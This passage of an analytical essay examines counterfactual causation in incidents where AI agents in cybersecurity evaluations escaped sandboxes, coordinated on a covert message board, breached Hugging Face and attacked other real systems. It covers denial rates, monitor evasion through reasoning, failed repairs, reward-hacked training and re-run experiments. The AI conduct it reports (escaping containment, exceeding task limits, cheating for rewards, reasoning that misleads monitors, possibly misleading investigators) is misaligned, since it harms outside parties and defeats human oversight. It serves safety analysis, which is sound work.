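| Model | Actions denied | Behaviour after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried something similar, which auto mode denied again |
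| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real target |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the first two attacks but might not have stopped the third. Auto mode looks more effective against Mythos 5 than against Opus 4.7 if judged only by denials, but Opus 4.7 was the model that usually gave up. For the internal model, the result depends on whether one of the few denials would have come before the harm, and we can't determine that from the overall denial rate of 7%.

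OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitoring it now uses, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI also says that during its investigation it used hindsight to make the monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. As with the software that Uber revised after the Tempe crash, success on the incident that prompted the changes is weak evidence about the next one. OpenAI doesn't say how often the monitor raises false alarms.

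The agents' reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, in which the model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This ablation is good evidence that the reasoning caused the low flag rate.

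### The alerts that people did receive

An alert can prevent harm only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had already received several. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, another alert led to the discovery that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board.

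OpenAI writes in its technical report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter account it published the same day that they "should have". Neither version says what the response would have been, so neither is a claim about prevention. If OpenAI had stopped all ExploitGym runs until it had built a safer environment, those runs could not have attacked Hugging Face in July. That claim is about as firm as a counterfactual claim can be. A thorough response in May might have done even more, because OpenAI was still training the research model then, in an environment that had a message board and a way onto the internet.

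OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule might have mattered more than a better monitor, because the responders on 27 June identified the activity correctly and still let it continue. OpenAI could test the rule by mixing old alerts into drills, provided the people on duty did not recognise them.

### The repair of early July

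OpenAI responded on 5 and 6 July, and what happened next is the closest this case comes to a real test of prevention. The agents had taken over a service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew a shared password, blocked the route to administrator access and limited the requests agents could make. The rebuild also wiped the message board.

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined begin at about nine that evening. Shortly after midnight, agents reached the internet again. By the next afternoon they had a new message board.

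So closing the known weakness did not prevent the intrusion. If OpenAI had tested the rebuilt service by replaying the commands that gave the agents control in June, those commands would have failed, and an engineer might have wrongly called the repair a success. The real agents also failed with some of the old methods, but then they found others.

This was still only one trial, and the July runs differed from the June ones. OpenAI launched large new batches of agents, which could explain some of the difference in behaviour. The trial shows that this repair was not enough, but it does not show that every similar repair would have failed.

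The agents found a second way out only after OpenAI had closed the first, whereas in ordinary overdetermination an investigator can discover the second cause by looking. Testing suspected causes in pairs doesn't solve this problem, because nobody has a complete list of the possible ways out.

Suppose a sandbox has five hidden flaws and the agents have a 60% chance of finding each one, independently, in a week. They have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Closing one flaw lowers that chance to 97%, and closing four lowers it to 60%. Given that the agents escaped, the probability that closing one particular flaw would have kept them in is only about 2%. Almost any single flaw would therefore fail the but-for test, even though closing all five would have kept the agents in.

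The answer changes if the alternative design removes a whole class of routes. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all outgoing network traffic from these sandboxes and the agents' access to the package service. It later removed the service from that environment. If it had done this on 5 July, the agents would have had no connected service to exploit, and the attack would have been much less likely.

Anthropic similarly believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is plausible because someone had left the connection open by mistake, but it assumes that the isolation would have held. OpenAI had tested its sandbox's restrictions, and its agents still got out. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Mythos 5 tried to get past its sandbox boundary in about 60% of runs.

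### Tasks that nobody had solved

OpenAI says the agents kept looking for a way out partly because many had tasks they could not complete. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Of the tasks discussed, 93% came from the 198 unsolved ones and 7% from the other 700. Dividing each percentage by the size of its group gives 0.47 and 0.01, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up.

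This is an association, and several things could inflate it. An agent that has solved its task has little reason to ask for help, so the count may partly reflect which agents needed advice rather than which joined the attack. OpenAI could compare the two groups more directly by measuring the share of agents in each that attacked Hugging Face. It would also have to account for how many agents it assigned to each task and for differences between the programs involved, because some kinds of software may lead agents to look for other versions online.

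It is harder to decide whether to adjust for running time. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they reasoned more. If OpenAI had given the unsolved tasks larger budgets, budget size would be a confounder, and the analysis should adjust for it. But if the agents reasoned for longer because their tasks were impossible, the extra time is part of how impossible tasks lead agents to use the board, and adjusting for it would hide some of the effect.

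The unsolved tasks also differ from the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. That would be at least 269 tasks, but OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 198. Either the estimate is too high or models had passed at least 71 impossible tasks by some other method. They may have cheated, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

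OpenAI could settle much of this by running the same agents in a sealed copy of the environment, once with all the tasks and once with only the solvable ones, and counting the escape attempts. A third run could keep the impossible tasks but give agents an acceptable way to stop.

Anthropic tried something close to the second option. One of its incidents began when the internal research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for it and ended up attacking a stranger's system. Anthropic resumed the run with a new instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When the run resumed from the discovery that the target was gone, the model quit within four turns every time. When it resumed from a later point, when the model was already debating whether the internet was real, the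 model quit within ten turns in only 40% of runs. An exit seems to work best before the agent has put effort into an alternative.

In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. Anthropic has not re-run this case. A re-run is hardly necessary, because a working command would have ended the run before the model broke into anyone's system.

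### What training rewarded

OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. It found cases where a model earned a reward for getting around its restrictions. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but gained access to the original and copied it. OpenAI then measured how often such behaviour occurred during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

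The rewards plausibly caused these increases, but a trend can't establish that. A model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model may find more ways around a restriction even if no reward favours doing so. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the faulty tasks. An easier step would be to compare the scores of cheating and honest runs on the same tasks, much like the comparison it made when it investigated ChatGPT's goblins.

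The best experimental evidence that such training can lead to such an attack comes from a simplified simulation of the incident that Anthropic built. The task had no honest solution, a message board held notes from other agents, and the only way to reach the flag was through a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic tested eight ordinary Claude models, and none attacked. It also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating, and that version attacked in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%).

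In the terms used in the Lipitor case, this supports general causation, because rewarding an AI model for cheating can make it carry out an attack of this kind. It leaves specific causation open because Anthropic used a different company's model, made the break-ins easy on purpose and trained for the bad behaviour, whereas OpenAI had rewarded such behaviour by accident and to an unknown extent. The result also suggests that an impossible task and a message board are not enough by themselves to cause such an attack.

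### What outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board.

From this, the investigators could trace the order of events and who had given instructions to whom. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most carried on regardless. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 had mentioned access to the scorer, or information about it, as a reason.

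Most of the limits on the investigation concern counterfactual claims. The investigators did not have the research model, so they could not restore one of its runs, change something and see whether the agent still joined the attack. OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, which excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so they did not check its claims.

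The investigators also estimate that their records covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data for a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators say they could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. Using a different company's model would have removed one obvious reason to doubt the analysis, but it would not have eliminated ordinary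 errors.

They also say they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

METR had described a fuller kind of investigation in July. Wijk and colleagues list three of its questions that they did not cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. The second question is explicitly counterfactual, and saved transcripts alone aren't enough to answer it. OpenAI could still begin to answer it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which remains in use. The investigators had 122 of its transcripts from the message board, and researchers could resume these runs in a simulation of the systems that the agents attacked, with one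 thing changed.

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that others in the industry wanted answers to questions such as how the model had rationalised its behaviour. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study. The reports in August partly met these demands, but OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, far too few for anyone else to repeat the analysis. Anthropic, by contrast, published its full Mythos 5 transcript.

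### When re-runs changed the explanation

Anthropic's investigation shows how important access to the model can be. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic described three incidents, and it later added a fourth. In each, it had wrongly told a Claude model that it was in an exercise without internet access. Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. Claude had kept writing that its targets were simulated, and Anthropic took this as the reason for the attacks.

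If that was the reason, evidence that the targets were real should have stopped the attacks. In September Anthropic reported a test of this. It re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package to a public site, after editing the preceding output to make it clearer that the site was real. The share of re-runs in which the model acknowledged that the site might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet ended the uploads by that route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs, so a test that counted only the original action would have overstated the effect.

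Anthropic no longer accepts its July explanation. It now says that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever let the model continue, and that the company relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

The re-runs of Opus 4.7 gave a different result. This model had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

| Added to the transcript | Runs that acted against the real company |
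|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so further evidence of this made no difference, but the notice about permission did. If the re-runs resemble the original, the formula for the probability of necessity implies that the notice would have prevented at least two thirds of the failures at this step. For more serious actions, such as changing data or trying to get past a login, the rate fell from 21% to 2%, so under the same assumption the notice would have prevented at least 90%. Anthropic included unedited re-runs, the control that several methods for diagnosing failed agents lack.

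Re-runs can also show that a good result was luck. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic resumed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the name was replaced with a fictitious one, it never did. The real name was apparently necessary for the model to stop, but stopping was unlikely even with it.

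These experiments have limits. Another Claude model supplied the replies from the outside world, and each re-run began partway through an attack, so the model being tested already had a record of harmful actions to continue. The position of an edit also matters. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when Anthropic's reminder to stay within its task came immediately before a decision, but in 40% when three turns separated the two. This is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, because production instructions come at the start of a run and some of the July agents worked for days.

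Anthropic also gave the transcripts to newer models, much as Waymo simulated its software in other drivers' crashes. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of re-runs, compared with about 85% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 100% for Claude Opus 5. But at a key point in the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. Some of these attacks would probably not have happened with a different model, but the newest model is not the safest in every situation.

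All of these findings still come from a company's investigation of its own models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks of access, during which METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Foreseeability mainly concerns legal causation. The state may also have to prove factual causation, for which California courts, like Florida's, usually apply a substantial-factor test. Conduct that fails the but-for test normally fails this test too. How much California has to prove depends on the laws it relies on, since a state seeking penalties for an unlawful business practice may not have to show that the practice harmed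 anyone.

The state's case on causation will depend heavily on which alternative it says OpenAI should have adopted. If it argues that OpenAI should have fixed a particular flaw sooner, OpenAI can point to the early July repair and argue that the agents would have found another flaw. That argument would be harder to make against a design that cut the sandboxes off completely, or one that combined isolation with monitoring and a rule for stopping runs.

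OpenAI's own claims could help California. The company says its production setup makes such attacks far rarer and its current monitoring would have raised the alarm a day before the breach. It presented these findings as reasons to trust its products, but a court could also read them as evidence that better safeguards were available. To weaken that evidence, OpenAI would have to point out the same gaps an independent critic would, such as the unnamed model and the use of hindsight to improve the monitor.

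The easiest of California's alternatives to defend may be the simplest, in which OpenAI keeps its evaluations switched off until it has rebuilt the sandboxes. OpenAI knew on 5 July that agents in those evaluations had taken control of an internal service. With the evaluations off, no agents would have been running to look for another way out.
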